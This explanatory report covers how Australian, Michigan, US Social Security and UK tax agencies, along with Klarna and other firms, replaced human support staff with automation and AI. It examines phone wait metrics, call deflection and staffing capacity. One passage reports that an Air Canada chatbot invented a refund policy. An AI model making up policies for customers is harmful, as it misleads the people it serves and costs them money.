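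Members of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The department lost those cases but kept using the method. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at its first tier, so one person's win was of little use to anyone else. Its members could cancel a debt but couldn't stop the department from calculating the next one in the same way. The Royal Commission recommended a system for spotting tribunal cases that raise significant legal questions. According to briefing papers released by Services Australia (2026), as the department is now called, by August 2025 it had fully carried out 24 of the 26 recommendations it was responsible for, but not this one.

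Neither agency had the capacity to handle the disputes it was creating. A year after MiDAS began, tasks from older cases still made up a third of the Michigan agency's workload, and the consultancy CSG expected the backlog to continue. When the Australian department was sending 20,000 letters a week, spending even half an hour on each would have required about 270 more full-time staff.

### What more staff would have prevented

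Hiring those people would not have made the debts lawful. An averaged income can't show that somebody was overpaid in a particular fortnight, whether a person or a computer calculates it. The 47.5% reversal rate in Michigan gives some idea of how often decisions based on such a figure are overturned even when staff take part in them.

Australia's second example is older than Robodebt. From the early 1990s until 2020, when a payslip covered days in more than one benefit fortnight, Centrelink divided the earnings evenly between those fortnights. This practice, known as income apportionment, caused smaller errors than Robodebt because it spread one payslip over a few weeks, not a year's income over 26 fortnights. When Services Australia recalculated a sample of cases, almost all still showed an overpayment, though some amounts rose and others fell. But the practice had no sound legal basis,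 and it continued even in the years when compliance officers checked debts by hand. In September 2025 the government introduced a bill to validate it retrospectively.

The shortage of staff caused a different harm. The agency did no averaging in Martin's case. Both sets of figures were genuine and it was reasonable to compare them, but nobody asked her why they differed. An agency with a lawful rule and no staff makes fewer false accusations, but people like Martin still can't get them withdrawn.

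Relying on staff also limits how much harm a bad rule can do. Officers who handle 20,000 cases a year can't raise hundreds of thousands of false debts before the courts rule against the practice. They might also have objected to what they were doing, but objections help only if managers listen, and the department ignored tribunal members who had far more standing than a compliance officer.

A later Australian case shows how a human can take part in a process without deciding its outcome. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, which governs what job seekers must do to keep their benefits, a staff member decided whether somebody had a reasonable excuse for missing a requirement. If the staff member found none, the system could cancel the payment with no further human discretion. In 2022, Parliament required officials to consider the person's circumstances before cancelling a payment, but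 the process stayed the same until July 2024. Services Australia said in briefing papers that it had been instructed that the amendment was meant to support existing practice.

### Rebuilding the phone lines

Michigan's recovery is hard to measure. Since August 2015 only trained staff have made fraud findings, and in 2022 the state awarded a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS, according to Bridge Michigan. In 2025 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency received 586,921 calls and held 119,719 appointments in person, by phone or by video, according to its *UIA 2025 annual report highlights progress toward a better unemployment insurance experience* (2026). The agency received nearly two calls for every claim it approved. The appointments give claimants a definite way to reach a person, but these totals don't show how long callers waited or whether the agency replaced the people it laid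 off.

Australia offers a better test. By early 2024, waits on Centrelink's phone lines were twice as long as in 2018–19, and the agency was playing millions of congestion messages, which tell callers the lines are too busy to take their calls. SBS's *Hours on hold* reports that the government provided A$228 million and the agency hired 3,000 front-line staff. Most of the figures below come from ministerial briefing papers that Services Australia (2025) released, and the latest come from Shorten, in *Services Australia’s ‘cringe’ dance videos spark taxpayer backlash*.

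| | 2018–19 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | Jan–Mar 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait, Centrelink | 15 min 32 s | 30 min 37 s | 21 min 48 s | 23 min 58 s |
| Centrelink calls answered within 15 minutes | 54% | 44% | 47% | not given |
| Congestion messages | 1.3 million | 15 million | 2.2 million | 0.65 million |

The new staff shortened waits within months. They started between late 2023 and January 2024, and the average wait fell from a peak of about 33 minutes in February to about 25 in May, according to Services Australia's *Opening Statement*. Waits have still not returned to the level of 2018–19, and the most recent quarter, when 790,024 callers hung up, was slightly worse than the year before it. The 2018–19 figures exclude callers who heard a busy signal, so the comparison is unfair to the present agency.

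Claim processing recovered more than call answering did. The backlog of Centrelink claims fell by two-thirds, to about 123,000. In 2024–25 the agency took an average of 37 days to process an age pension claim, half as long as in 2018–19. Unemployment benefit claims took nine days, down from 24. Faster decisions should also reduce calls, since fewer people need to ring to check on their claims.

Over the same period, the queue grew for formal reviews, in which a specialist called an Authorised Review Officer re-examines a disputed decision. At the end of June 2025, 72,772 reviews were waiting, about a third more than a year earlier. The agency began recruiting more review officers only then. Part of the queue may have had a legal cause, because by August the agency had paused about 15,000 review requests while it waited for clarity on income apportionment. But child support, which the agency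 also runs, had a similar problem. It gained about 500 staff (37%) in 2024–25, yet the average time to decide a domestic objection doubled from 97 days to 194. Closing the oldest cases first temporarily raises that average. The agency also said that new staff need time to build the skill and confidence for such work.

When an agency rebuilds its human channel, people can therefore get through to staff well before those staff are able to overturn decisions. The agency can train people within months to answer phones and process standard claims, but overturning a colleague's decision takes experience, so it has to move experienced staff from other work or wait for new staff to gain that experience. If it has let its experienced staff go, it may have nobody to train the new ones.

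In the year to June 2025, 6,530 public servants joined Services Australia and 4,868 left, so the agency hired about four people for each one it added to its workforce. Its managers described this turnover as well within the normal range for Australian public agencies. Any organisation that stops hiring for a year to save money can therefore expect to lose a noticeable part of its human channel without dismissing anyone.

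The extra money is also temporary. The 2026 budget provides about A$1.75 billion over two years, according to Services Australia's *Entity resources and planned performance* (2026). It funds 2,844 of the agency's 30,212 posts in 2026–27, down from 4,241 under the previous package a year earlier. Planned spending on customer service drops by 18% in 2028–29, from A$3.30 billion to A$2.69 billion, though the government may renew the funding, as it did in 2026. In both 2023–24 and 2024–25, the agency missed its target of serving 70% of customers within 15 minutes, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Services Australia*. The target stays at 70% through 2029–30.

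## Telephone lines at US Social Security and the UK tax authority

The US Social Security Administration and HMRC, the UK tax authority, have tried to run their phone lines with fewer people by moving callers to automated services. Both now report much shorter waits. Some of the improvement is real, but the published figures leave out many callers, and Social Security shortened its queue partly by reassigning staff from other work to the phones.

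### Fewer staff and an automated phone agent

Social Security, which pays retirement and disability benefits, had 57,384 employees in January 2025 and 49,880 a year later. This drop of about 7,500 people (13%) was its largest one-year loss on record, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*. President Trump's administration offered staff in every role incentives to leave, and more than 3,500 left within its first 100 days. The departures that year included nearly 1,800 specialists who process claims and nearly 1,300 people who deal with callers and visitors. The agency hired fewer than 100 people in 2025.

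The SSA had started to automate its national phone line before these cuts. In August 2024 it moved the line to a new platform, which includes an AI agent that answers 74 common questions in conversation. Callers can also use automated menus to check a claim or order a replacement Medicare card. Automation handled about 300,000 calls a month in the year to September 2024 and almost 2.9 million a month in the following year, according to *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the agency's Office of the Inspector General.

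The line received about 94 million calls in the year to September 2025. Automation handled 35 million and employees 33 million. Callers abandoned 23 million, and the other 3 million got a busy message.

The agency says it served 65% more callers than the year before, which implies about 41 million calls in the earlier year. Automation handled fewer than 4 million of those, so employees must have answered roughly 37 million, more than they did in 2025. Automation therefore accounts for the whole increase. This estimate is rough because the inspector general did not check the earlier year's figures, and until April 2025 the agency counted each automated response as a separate call, which may have inflated the later total.

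### How Social Security measures a wait

The agency's main published figure is the "average speed of answer". Callers who face an estimated wait of more than five minutes can hang up and keep their place in the queue until an employee rings back. Anyone who accepts the first offer of a callback counts as having waited zero minutes.

This makes a large difference because most people accept. Employees answered 9.3 million callers who had stayed on hold and called back 23.8 million, so out of every 100 people who reached an employee, 28 had held and 72 had taken a callback. Those who held waited 59 minutes on average, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*. The inspector general gives an average of 108.6 minutes for a callback. The two ways of averaging are:

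callbacks counted as zero = (28 × 59 + 72 × 0) / 100 = 16.5 minutes

callbacks counted in full = (28 × 59 + 72 × 108.6) / 100 = 94.7 minutes

The first result is close to the official average for the year, about 15 minutes. The second is the average time it took to reach a human.

Waiting for a callback is less unpleasant than listening to hold music, so 95 minutes overstates the inconvenience. But the agency does not tell people how long they will wait for the callback, and it stops trying after three unanswered attempts. At the end of each day it cancels any callbacks that staff have not made, and those people have to ring again.

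The published average also falls when more people choose callbacks, even if nobody gets through sooner. If everyone on hold waits an hour, the average is 30 minutes when half of callers hold and 12 minutes when a fifth do.

The average wait excludes callers who never reach anyone. About 25 million calls in the year ended without any service. In March 2025 the published average fell from 26 minutes to 20, but in 29% of attempts to reach an employee, callers heard a message to call back later. Australia's Centrelink had kept its average steady in the same way, by blocking calls before they joined the queue.

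### How much the service improved

The Social Security Administration claimed a turnaround in a December 2025 news release, *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security*. It pointed out that the inspector general had found its published figures accurate and its phone service better. The less flattering measures in the audit also support the claim that phone service improved.

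| | October 2024 | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published average wait | 13 min | 30 min | 7 min |
| Average wait on hold | 51 min | 100 min | 19 min |
| Average wait for a callback | 109 min | 152 min | 62 min |
| Calls abandoned in the queue | 1.6 million | 3.4 million | 0.9 million |
| Employees available for calls | 4,672 | 4,518 | 4,899 |

Every kind of wait was shorter in September than in the previous October, so the improvement did not come only from counting callbacks as zero-minute waits. However, the news release starts its comparison in January, when a new law affecting 3.2 million beneficiaries had brought a surge of calls. The published average fell from 30 minutes to 12 between January and May, even though the phone team lost about 400 people. The end of the surge and more automation could explain the drop.

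In July the agency moved about 1,000 employees from its field offices to the phones, and the published average fell from 13.3 minutes to 7.5. The inspector general credits the year's improvement to staff moves like this one and to the new phone platform. Erlang C predicts a large drop of this kind when staff are added to a team that is close to its limit.

Frank Bisignano, who runs the agency, told Congress in June 2026 that waits had fallen from 42 minutes to under five. The 42-minute figure is the peak from November 2023. He defended the method, saying, "We measure it the same way every industry does," according to *Social Security chief touts customer service metrics* (2026), an article on Rep. Larson's office website. Even if other call centres use the same measure, they may still publish the figures that put it in context. Social Security removed its average hold and callback times from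 its website in 2025. According to Nextgov, Bisignano said this was because long waits would discourage people from calling. Without those figures, outsiders can't repeat the calculation above for 2026.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, who requested the audit, accused Bisignano of lying about waits. Her staff had made test calls in June 2025 and waited an hour and 45 minutes on average, though many calls dropped. The audit's average for callers who waited on hold that month was 64.5 minutes, compared with a published average of 13.3. Bisignano and the agency had used "wait time" and "average speed of answer" interchangeably, which can badly mislead callers even when the figure itself is correct.

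Another critic argued in a blog post, *I Don't Think We Can Trust This Report* (2025), that the inspector general's office had lost its independence and now answered to the White House. The post accepted that the audit's figures were probably technically accurate but doubted that they were meaningful. Its concern about independence is a reason to distrust the audit's praise, but not the long hold and callback times, since those embarrassed the administration.

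### Where the phone staff came from

Field-office employees can't do their usual work on days when they answer the national line. Agency managers told the inspector general that they had seen no major problems in the offices as a result, but the auditors did not test that claim. The transfers continued after the audit. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities cites reports that another 500 field-office employees moved in December 2025, 800 people who processed claims and other requests in January 2026, and staff from digital services and disability adjudication in February. By June the agency had reassigned more than 2,000 people.

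Many callers need something that an employee on the national line can't finish. Kathleen Romig, a former Social Security official who now works at the Center, explained in NPR's *Efforts to shrink Social Security’s phone wait times are putting a strain* that a field-office employee often has to process a claim taken by phone or solve the caller's problem. If that employee is now answering phones, callers get through sooner but wait longer for a result.

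By December 2025, local offices had a backlog of more than 12 million unprocessed transactions, such as claims and changes of address, and the central processing centres had another 6 million. In August, more than half of retirees and bereaved relatives had waited over a month for an appointment to apply for benefits. The agency advertises that people with appointments wait only six minutes, but it counts only the time after they arrive at the office.

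The agency also reports improvements, with waits in field offices down nearly 30% in the year to September 2025 and the backlog of initial disability claims a third below its June 2024 peak. The smaller backlog is weak evidence of how the staff cuts affected service, because state employees handle most of those claims and the federal resignation drive did not cover them. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Needs to Address the Trump Administration Turmoil* adds that applications have been falling for 15 years.

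The queue for disability appeal hearings, by contrast, grew by more than 73,000 people between January 2025 and February 2026, to nearly 344,000. Over roughly the same period, the agency lost 13% of the judges who hear these cases. A hearing puts a refused applicant in front of someone with the power to grant the benefit, so this queue matters more than the phone queue for reaching someone who can decide a case. The phone transfers did not cause the loss of judges, but they show why a shorter phone queue is weak evidence about the agency as a whole.

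Staff who moved to the phones may also have little authority over the calls they take. Representative Don Beyer said at the June hearing that staff who joined the line temporarily used to train for months and now reportedly trained for three hours. The employees' union said managers were telling staff to finish calls within five or six minutes. The agency had also corrected its training materials after the news site GovExec reported that they gave staff badly wrong guidance on callers with suicidal thoughts. Front-line staff also have fewer experts to consult, since the agency has cut most of the regional staff who answered their questions about complicated rules.

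Bisignano said in June that technology had saved the equivalent of 2,500 years of staff time, about a third of the work the departed employees would have done in a year. He told the hearing that the agency had "the right amount of staff in the right places". The agency planned to fill 1,000 posts in 2026 but, according to the union, expected to lose 2,000 people. Training a new claims specialist typically takes two years, and at the start of 2026 fewer than 850 of the agency's roughly 50,000 employees were in their first two years of federal service. The phone line passes the test of reach more easily than in early 2025, but it relies on experienced people whom the agency is not replacing.

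### Whether automated calls were solved calls

Social Security counts a call as handled by automation when the caller gets service from the automated system and does not go on to an employee. This is a containment rate, so it includes people who got a useless answer and hung up. But it excludes callers who leave before giving any response or completing a task, of whom there were 3.8 million between May and September 2025.

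In the agency's satisfaction survey, 87% of respondents said the first contact had resolved their issue. Only people who had spoken to an employee could take part, so the result does not cover callers who dealt only with automation. People who used automation can leave comments on the website, but those who gave up on an automated call seem unlikely to do so.

Many automated calls must have succeeded, since ordering a form or checking the status of a claim doesn't need a person. But if one in five of the 2.9 million automated calls a month left the problem unsolved and each of those callers rang back for a human, employees would receive 580,000 extra calls, about a fifth of the 2.8 million they answered in an average month.

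The agency could find out by checking how many people contact it again about the same matter within a few weeks, by phone, online or at an office. It already reviews transcripts of automated calls, so experienced staff could judge a random sample and publish the share with correct and complete answers. The most convincing evidence would come from an experiment that sends a small, random group of callers straight to an employee. The agency could then compare this group with other callers on how many made contact again and how many eventually got what they were entitled to.

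### HMRC's closed helplines

HMRC was more direct about moving people away from its phones. It permanently closed its VAT registration line in May 2023, according to the National Audit Office's *Customer service* (2024). That summer it gave taxpayers two working days' notice before closing the helpline for Self Assessment, the system of annual tax returns, for three months. In October it closed a line for people dealing with deceased people's estates, and from December the Self Assessment line took only priority queries for a time.

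The summer closure released 350 staff, whom HMRC could move to other lines and to its backlog of post. HMRC considered the closure a success because more people used its online services and the number of returns and payments did not fall. Closing the VAT line also cut the average time to register a business from 40 working days to 20 by September. Some people who need a human are better off when staff process their applications instead of answering calls about them.

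But HMRC did not find out what happened to people who failed to get help online. It relied mainly on exit surveys, which showed falling satisfaction. Some of the work that disappeared from HMRC's figures had moved to charities that advise vulnerable taxpayers. These charities reported large increases in calls to their own helplines, which they lacked the staff and money to answer.

In March 2024 HMRC announced that it would close the Self Assessment line from April to September every year and open the VAT line for only five days a month. After an outcry, it dropped the plan the next day, 20 March (BBC News, *People face 23-minute wait for HMRC helplines*). HMRC had counted on the closures to release about 520 staff, so dropping the plan left it with more calls to answer and no extra money. The Treasury provided £51 million that May, hours after the National Audit Office published its report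 (Williams, 2024, *HMRC gets £51m to improve helplines*).

### Cutting staff on a forecast

HMRC's difficulties began with a savings target that depended on people calling less. In 2021 it agreed to save £75 million a year on customer service by 2024–25, and a later review raised this to £149 million. It aimed to reduce phone and postal contacts by 30% over three years. Instead, calls rose from 35.2 million in 2021–22 to 38.3 million in 2022–23, and incoming post rose from 19 million items to 22 million. Calls fell to about 36.5 million in 2023–24, still above the 2021–22 level.

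People opened their online tax accounts and the HMRC app 199 million times in 2022–23, up from 62 million in 2016–17. But checking a tax code on an app doesn't necessarily replace a call, since many people who do it would never have rung. When the National Audit Office tested HMRC's chatbot, about half of the sample queries would still have needed an adviser. In an HMRC survey, 69% of people who had used both the phone and online services had rung because they couldn't resolve the matter online.

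The time HMRC advisers spent on calls also fell by less than the number of calls. Advisers answered 22% fewer calls in 2022–23 than in 2019–20, but each took 21% longer, at nearly 14 minutes, so the total time fell by only about 6% (0.78 × 1.21 ≈ 0.94). Calls may have become longer partly because simple questions moved online, leaving advisers with harder ones. The auditors thought that advisers might also have become less efficient, or that people who finally got through were raising several problems at once, in which case long waits would make calls longer.

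Better online forms would not remove the cause of most calls to HMRC. It classed 72% of its calls in 2023–24 as failure demand, up from 65% five years earlier. These are calls that result from HMRC's mistakes and delays, from customers' own errors, and from people asking what has happened to their case. A separate study by two professional bodies found that more than a third of attempts to contact HMRC were to chase progress, according to CIOT's *PAC report criticises HMRC's customer service deterioration* (2025). An office that cuts staff before its post is under control will therefore get more of these calls and have fewer people to answer them.

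In January 2024 HMRC estimated that, without further savings or changes, it would need 4,150 more staff in the coming year than it could afford. If every planned improvement worked, it would still be about 950 short. Yet its budget required a 14% cut in front-line staff within the year, after a 9% fall over the previous four years. The National Audit Office recommended that HMRC plan cuts only after digital improvements had taken effect and it could estimate the savings with confidence.

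### What counts as an answered call

HMRC aims for its advisers to answer 85% of people who want to speak to one. In the first 11 months of 2023–24, they answered about 67% of those people, but only 45% of all calls.

HMRC received the equivalent of 36.5 million calls a year. It deflected 12.3 million of them, meaning that the call ended after a recorded message pointed the caller to other services. Some messages only suggested going online, while others ended the call. Advisers answered 16.3 million of the remaining 24.2 million calls, or 67%. The target excludes deflected calls, although some of those callers had surely rung to speak to a person.

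Under this measure, HMRC could have met its target without answering any more calls. If it had deflected another 5 million people who would otherwise have given up or got a busy message, advisers would have answered 16.3 million of 19.2 million calls, or 85%. HMRC did not know whether the people it deflected had solved their problems. Only 28% of those who heard such a message were satisfied, compared with 63% of those who spoke to an adviser.

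HMRC's average wait also leaves out some callers and part of the wait. The Treasury minister Livermore (2026), in *Revenue and Customs*, told Parliament that the clock starts when the automated messages end. Those messages took about three minutes in early 2024. The average covers only calls that advisers answered. In 2022–23 it was 16 minutes and 24 seconds, but adding the time other callers queued before giving up brings it to more than 20 minutes for each answered call. HMRC also cut people off after 70 minutes on hold, which removed some of the longest waits from the average. It did this to 43,690 callers in 11 months of 2023–24, up from 6,875 in all of 2022–23.

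### The accusation and the recovery

In January 2025 Parliament's spending watchdog, the Public Accounts Committee, published *HMRC Customer Service and Accounts* (2025). The MPs wrote that HMRC had been "too willing to let its telephone services fail" in the hope of pushing people online (Markson, 2025, *PAC chair defends criticism of HMRC’s customer service approach*). HMRC's chief executive, Jim Harra, called the accusation "completely baseless" and said waits had fallen by 17 minutes since the previous April (BBC News, *HMRC denies 'deliberately poor' phone service*). HMRC later rejected several of the committee's recommendations.

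HMRC deliberately closed phone lines to move people online, and it also expected the closures to improve its published answer rate. There is less evidence that it deliberately kept people waiting on the lines that stayed open. HMRC had spent an extra £36 million on temporary customer service staff in 2023–24, which suggests it was not trying to make the service worse, and the staff shortage is enough to explain the long waits.

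The service has since recovered on its main measures. The figures for the last two years come from ICAEW's *Opinions mixed on HMRC performance for 2025/26*.

| | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to reach an adviser that succeeded | 71.1% | 66.4% | 71.5% | 85.1% |
| Average wait | 16 min 24 s | nearly 23 min | 18 min 38 s | 12 min 35 s |
| Callers who waited over 10 minutes | not given | not given | 60.6% | 48.2% |

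HMRC met its answering target in 2025–26 for the first time since 2017–18. Deflecting callers can raise the answer rate, but waits also fell by six minutes, so more people probably got through sooner. HMRC says that growing use of its digital services gives advisers more time for complicated queries and people who need extra help. The Treasury's extra money could also explain the improvement, and these totals don't show how much each contributed. The average wait is still more than double the 2018–19 average of five minutes.

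HMRC's satisfaction score is little help in judging the phone service because it combines phone, webchat and digital services. The score was 77.8% in July 2026, according to HMRC, and has stayed near 79% through both the decline and the recovery. In most of 2023–24 it was 78.7%, although satisfaction with the phones alone was 43.5%. As more people go online, the score becomes even less sensitive to callers' experience. In a survey of 719 taxpayers and agents for 2025–26, HMRC scored 2.8 out of 10 for responsiveness, according to Ross Martin's *HMRC scores poorly again in annual charter assessment*. People with a grievance may be more likely to answer such a survey, but its responsiveness rating covers a part of the service that the main score obscures.

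People who reached an adviser did not always resolve their problem. Over most of 2023–24, 71% of people who spoke to an adviser said they had achieved what they needed that day, compared with 88% of those who used a digital service. Advisers probably got harder questions, so the gap does not show that they were worse at answering them. But HMRC reviewed a sample of calls and letters and found that staff had not fully followed procedures in 34% of cases. Reaching an adviser has become easier since then, though the evidence on advisers' authority is older and less encouraging.

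HMRC's capacity depends on another forecast. It must find £886 million in efficiency savings by 2028–29, about 15% of its planned spending and a larger share than any other department, according to the National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26* (2026). It also wants at least 90% of customer interactions to be digital by 2029–30, up from 78% in 2025–26, although growth in that share has slowed, according to Tax Adviser's *Technical Newsdesk* (2026).

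If the total number of interactions stays the same, raising the digital share to 90% would reduce non-digital interactions from 22% to 10% of the total, a fall of 55%. But if the remaining non-digital interactions take 50% longer on average, the workload would fall by only 32%. A helpline that cut its staff by 55% would then have a third fewer people than it needed.

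## Klarna and other companies that replaced support staff with AI

Klarna, a Swedish bank best known for letting shoppers pay in instalments, more or less replaced its support staff with AI. In 2025 it promised that customers could always reach a human and took on a few freelancers, but its AI went on handling the same share of inquiries. Klarna has a reputation for regretting the switch and hiring people again, which exaggerates how many it hired.

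### The work of 700 agents

In February 2024 Klarna announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. Fortune (2024) reported that the company said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and expected it to improve that year's profit by $40 million. Klarna also said that the average time to resolve a problem had fallen from 11 minutes to two, and that 25% fewer customers came back with the same problem.

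The 700 were not Klarna employees, because Klarna outsources its customer service (Fortune, 2024). Klarna's own headcount had fallen from 5,000 to 3,800 by August 2024, when the company was talking about shrinking to 2,000, but that fall is a poor guide to how many people were answering customers.

Only Klarna can check the chat figures, but outsiders can test whether they are consistent. If 700 agents handled 2.3 million chats in a month, working 160 hours each, every agent would finish about 20 chats an hour. At 11 minutes per chat, an agent would need nearly four chats open at once. That is feasible with text, so the estimate of 700 agents is plausible, but it depends heavily on how many chats an agent can handle at once. At two chats each, the same work would take about 1,300 agents.

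Klarna's AI handled two-thirds of the company's support chats but a much smaller share of the support work. In May 2025 Klarna still outsourced support to "a few thousand human agents", according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. If that meant 2,000 people, an AI doing the work of 700 accounted for about a quarter of the total. Human agents handled the phone calls and complicated complaints, which take longer.

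Klarna's accounts are more reliable but less specific. According to figures the newsletter Fintech Takes took from the prospectus for Klarna's stock market listing, customer service and operations cost $287 million in 2022, $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. These costs fell by 16% in the year before the assistant launched and by 15% in the launch year, so Klarna was already saving money by other means. The assistant may still have helped, because the value of purchases made through Klarna grew by 27% over those two years and support costs might otherwise have grown too.

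The technology writer Gergely Orosz tested Klarna's early AI assistant in 2024 and found that it recited the company's help pages accurately, then quickly passed him to a human. He called it a filter in front of customer support. Such a filter keeps human agents within reach and relies on them for anything the help pages don't cover.

### Two freelancers and a promise

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and ended up with "lower quality". He said customers should know that "there will be always a human if you want". Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reported that Klarna had two new freelance agents and was piloting an "Uber type of setup". People anywhere in Sweden could choose their own hours, with pay starting at 400 kronor (about $41), presumably per hour.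 Outside this scheme Klarna was still not replacing employees who left, and a spokesperson said it was "very much still AI-first".

The pilot aimed to recruit students, professionals and entrepreneurs, and Siemiatkowski thought keen Klarna customers might apply. The recruits would handle contacts that needed judgement or sympathy, while the AI kept the easy ones. Klarna told CX Dive, a trade publication, that the AI still handled two-thirds of inquiries, the same share as at launch, that response times had improved by 82%, and that repeat problems were down 25%. Going from 11 minutes to two is an 82% improvement, so the last two figures look like the February 2024 results repeated rather than new measurements.

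Siemiatkowski hoped that the freelancers would eventually replace the few thousand outsourced agents. This would change who did the work and perhaps how well they did it, but nothing Klarna announced implied that more people would be doing it. Because their hours are flexible, freelancers can log in when a queue builds up and a small team needs them, but they are not required to.

Six months later, Klarna was emphasizing AI again. Siemiatkowski told investors in November 2025 that the assistant did the work of 853 agents, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). The 22% increase could mean that the AI was solving harder problems, or just that more customers were asking easy questions. Outsiders can't tell which unless Klarna publishes the number of contacts and how long humans spend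 on each kind.

### Klarna's human channel in 2026

Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*, which its board signed in February 2026, describes a support channel that appears easy to reach. The AI assistant works around the clock in more than 25 markets. Customers can ask it for a human when it can't resolve a problem, or request a callback through the website. Klarna aims to settle most complaints within seven days and urgent ones within 72 hours.

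The human agents behind Klarna's AI assistant may pause payments, waive fees and, if a customer's circumstances justify it, write off a debt. Front-line staff pass serious complaints to specialists, and customers who remain unhappy can go to an ombudsman whom Klarna appoints. These are the company's rules, and data on how often agents use their discretion would better show how much authority they have in practice.

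Capacity is the hardest to judge because Klarna's staffing tables leave out the contractors' agents, who answer most of the customers who reach a human. Klarna had 3,149 staff at the end of 2025, including 354 consultants, down from 3,841 a year earlier. During the year 740 employees left, or 22% of those employed at the start. Klarna visits the contractors at least once a year and reviews their performance every week, so it must know how many agents they employ.

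Klarna also surveys customers after phone calls and chats, asking whether the contact resolved their problem and how satisfied they were. If Klarna published those scores separately for the AI and for human agents, readers could judge the quality of service better than they can from the number of agents whose work the AI is said to do.

In November 2026 Klarna announced a personal assistant that works through WhatsApp and iMessage and can handle chores such as returning a purchase (*From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026). If products like this catch on, many of the contacts reaching other companies' support lines will come from customers' AI systems. That would increase the number of contacts, as Zendesk's chief executive had noticed in his own habits, and staff at those companies would sometimes have to work out what the customer wanted.

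### Three other companies

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its cuts before they took effect. In July 2025 it said it would cut 45 support jobs because a new AI voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant, and let the staff stay.

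The bank's own figure of 2,000 calls should have raised doubts about removing 45 jobs. At ten minutes each, those calls would take about 330 hours, or the work of nine people on a 38-hour week. Removing 45 jobs would have made sense only if each call took about 50 minutes. HMRC made the same kind of mistake when it planned its cuts around a fall in calls that never happened. The bank could correct its mistake more cheaply because its experienced staff were still there.

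Such forecasts are tempting when competitors are making them too. Ivanova cites a 2025 survey of 2,000 chief executives in which 64% said fear of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they understood the benefits. Only a quarter of their AI projects had delivered the promised return. IBM, which ran the survey, sells AI and advice on using it. The technology has also improved a great deal since the survey.

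Salesforce, a business software company, went much further and has not reversed course in the same way. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in September 2025 that AI had allowed it to cut its support team from 9,000 people to about 5,000. The company said it had moved hundreds of support staff to other jobs and no longer needed to fill vacancies in support. According to Benioff, customers rated conversations with the AI about as highly as those with humans. Salesforce sells these AI agents, so his claims also promoted its product, but it is a case of heavy automation with no reported loss of service.

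Salesforce had two advantages that a benefits office or a small retailer would lack. A team of 5,000 can still absorb absences and busy mornings, unlike the team of 16 in the earlier queueing example. Its customers are also businesses that can take their valuable contracts elsewhere. Salesforce's experience shows that a company can safely automate a large part of its support, but it doesn't show what happens when only a handful of support staff remain.

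L'Oréal used AI to make its human advisers faster. Advisers used to need about ten minutes and 15 screens to issue a discount code, and now they type a request, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). If the 64% cut in handling time applied to every case, each adviser could handle nearly three times as many. A company could use that gain to answer people sooner or to employ fewer advisers. Making advisers faster helps a company keep a human channel with a small staff as much as reducing the number of customers who reach them.

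### What a human contact costs

Klarna's 2024 forecast of $40 million in savings works out to roughly $1.45 per chat over a year at the launch rate. Divided among 700 agents, it is about $57,000 each, or $30 per working hour. These savings are net of the AI's cost, so the agents must have cost somewhat more.

An extra AI chat can cost very little. In November 2022, Dada and colleagues interviewed BlackBeltHelp, a contractor that runs support desks for universities. Its clients paid for the engineers who trained the chatbot, not for each request it resolved. Today's AI agents use more computing power per request, and some suppliers charge for each resolved case. But an extra chat still doesn't require another employee.

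At $30 an hour, a difficult 20-minute call costs about $10. Whether that is worth it to the company depends on how much the customer brings in and how likely the customer is to leave. In 2025 Klarna's net operating income was about SEK 28.1 billion from 118 million active customers, or SEK 238 (roughly $25) per customer, and most of it comes from fees paid by shops. For such calls to pay for themselves within a year, four in ten would have to keep a customer who would otherwise have left. If each of those customers stayed for another five years, about one in 12 would be enough. The true thresholds are higher because income is larger than profit.

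For customers who bring in $500 a year, the same call pays for itself if it keeps one in 50 from leaving. A company that considers only money will answer its highest-paying customers quickly and leave the rest to the AI, even though a person with a $25 account may have a more serious problem.

Losing the goodwill of people who can't leave costs an organisation little, so it needs some other reason to value their time, such as a legal duty. A shopper who disputes a debt to Klarna can stop using it for new purchases but can't move the existing debt to a competitor. A benefits claimant has no other provider. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), an analysis of a state bill on access to human agents, points out that companies save money with chatbots partly by wasting customers' time. Company accounts don't include that lost time.

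Competition doesn't always protect human front-line agents either. Dada and colleagues calculated a scenario in which customers can go elsewhere if they dislike the service, training a chatbot is expensive, and wages are high. The company still profits most by employing no front-line agents, although the chatbot resolves only 59% of requests. The other 41% go straight to costlier experts, with no explanation of what has already been tried.

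Klarna's management expects AI to strengthen competition. On the company's earnings call for the third quarter of 2025 (reproduced in TickerTrends' *Earnings Transcript Finder*), it predicted that customers' AI agents would move their data between providers so easily that companies could no longer sustain "customer service minimization". This is plausible for payments and phone contracts, where switching is mostly paperwork, but easier switching would not help someone contesting a bill that is already due.

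Companies also pay when the AI gets something wrong, if the customer pursues it. Ivanova recalls that an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, and that the airline had to return $880 to a passenger despite arguing that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had said. Most people would not go to that trouble over a smaller sum. A human who can correct the error straight away saves the company a dispute only when the customer would otherwise have pursued one.

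### When giving up counts as success

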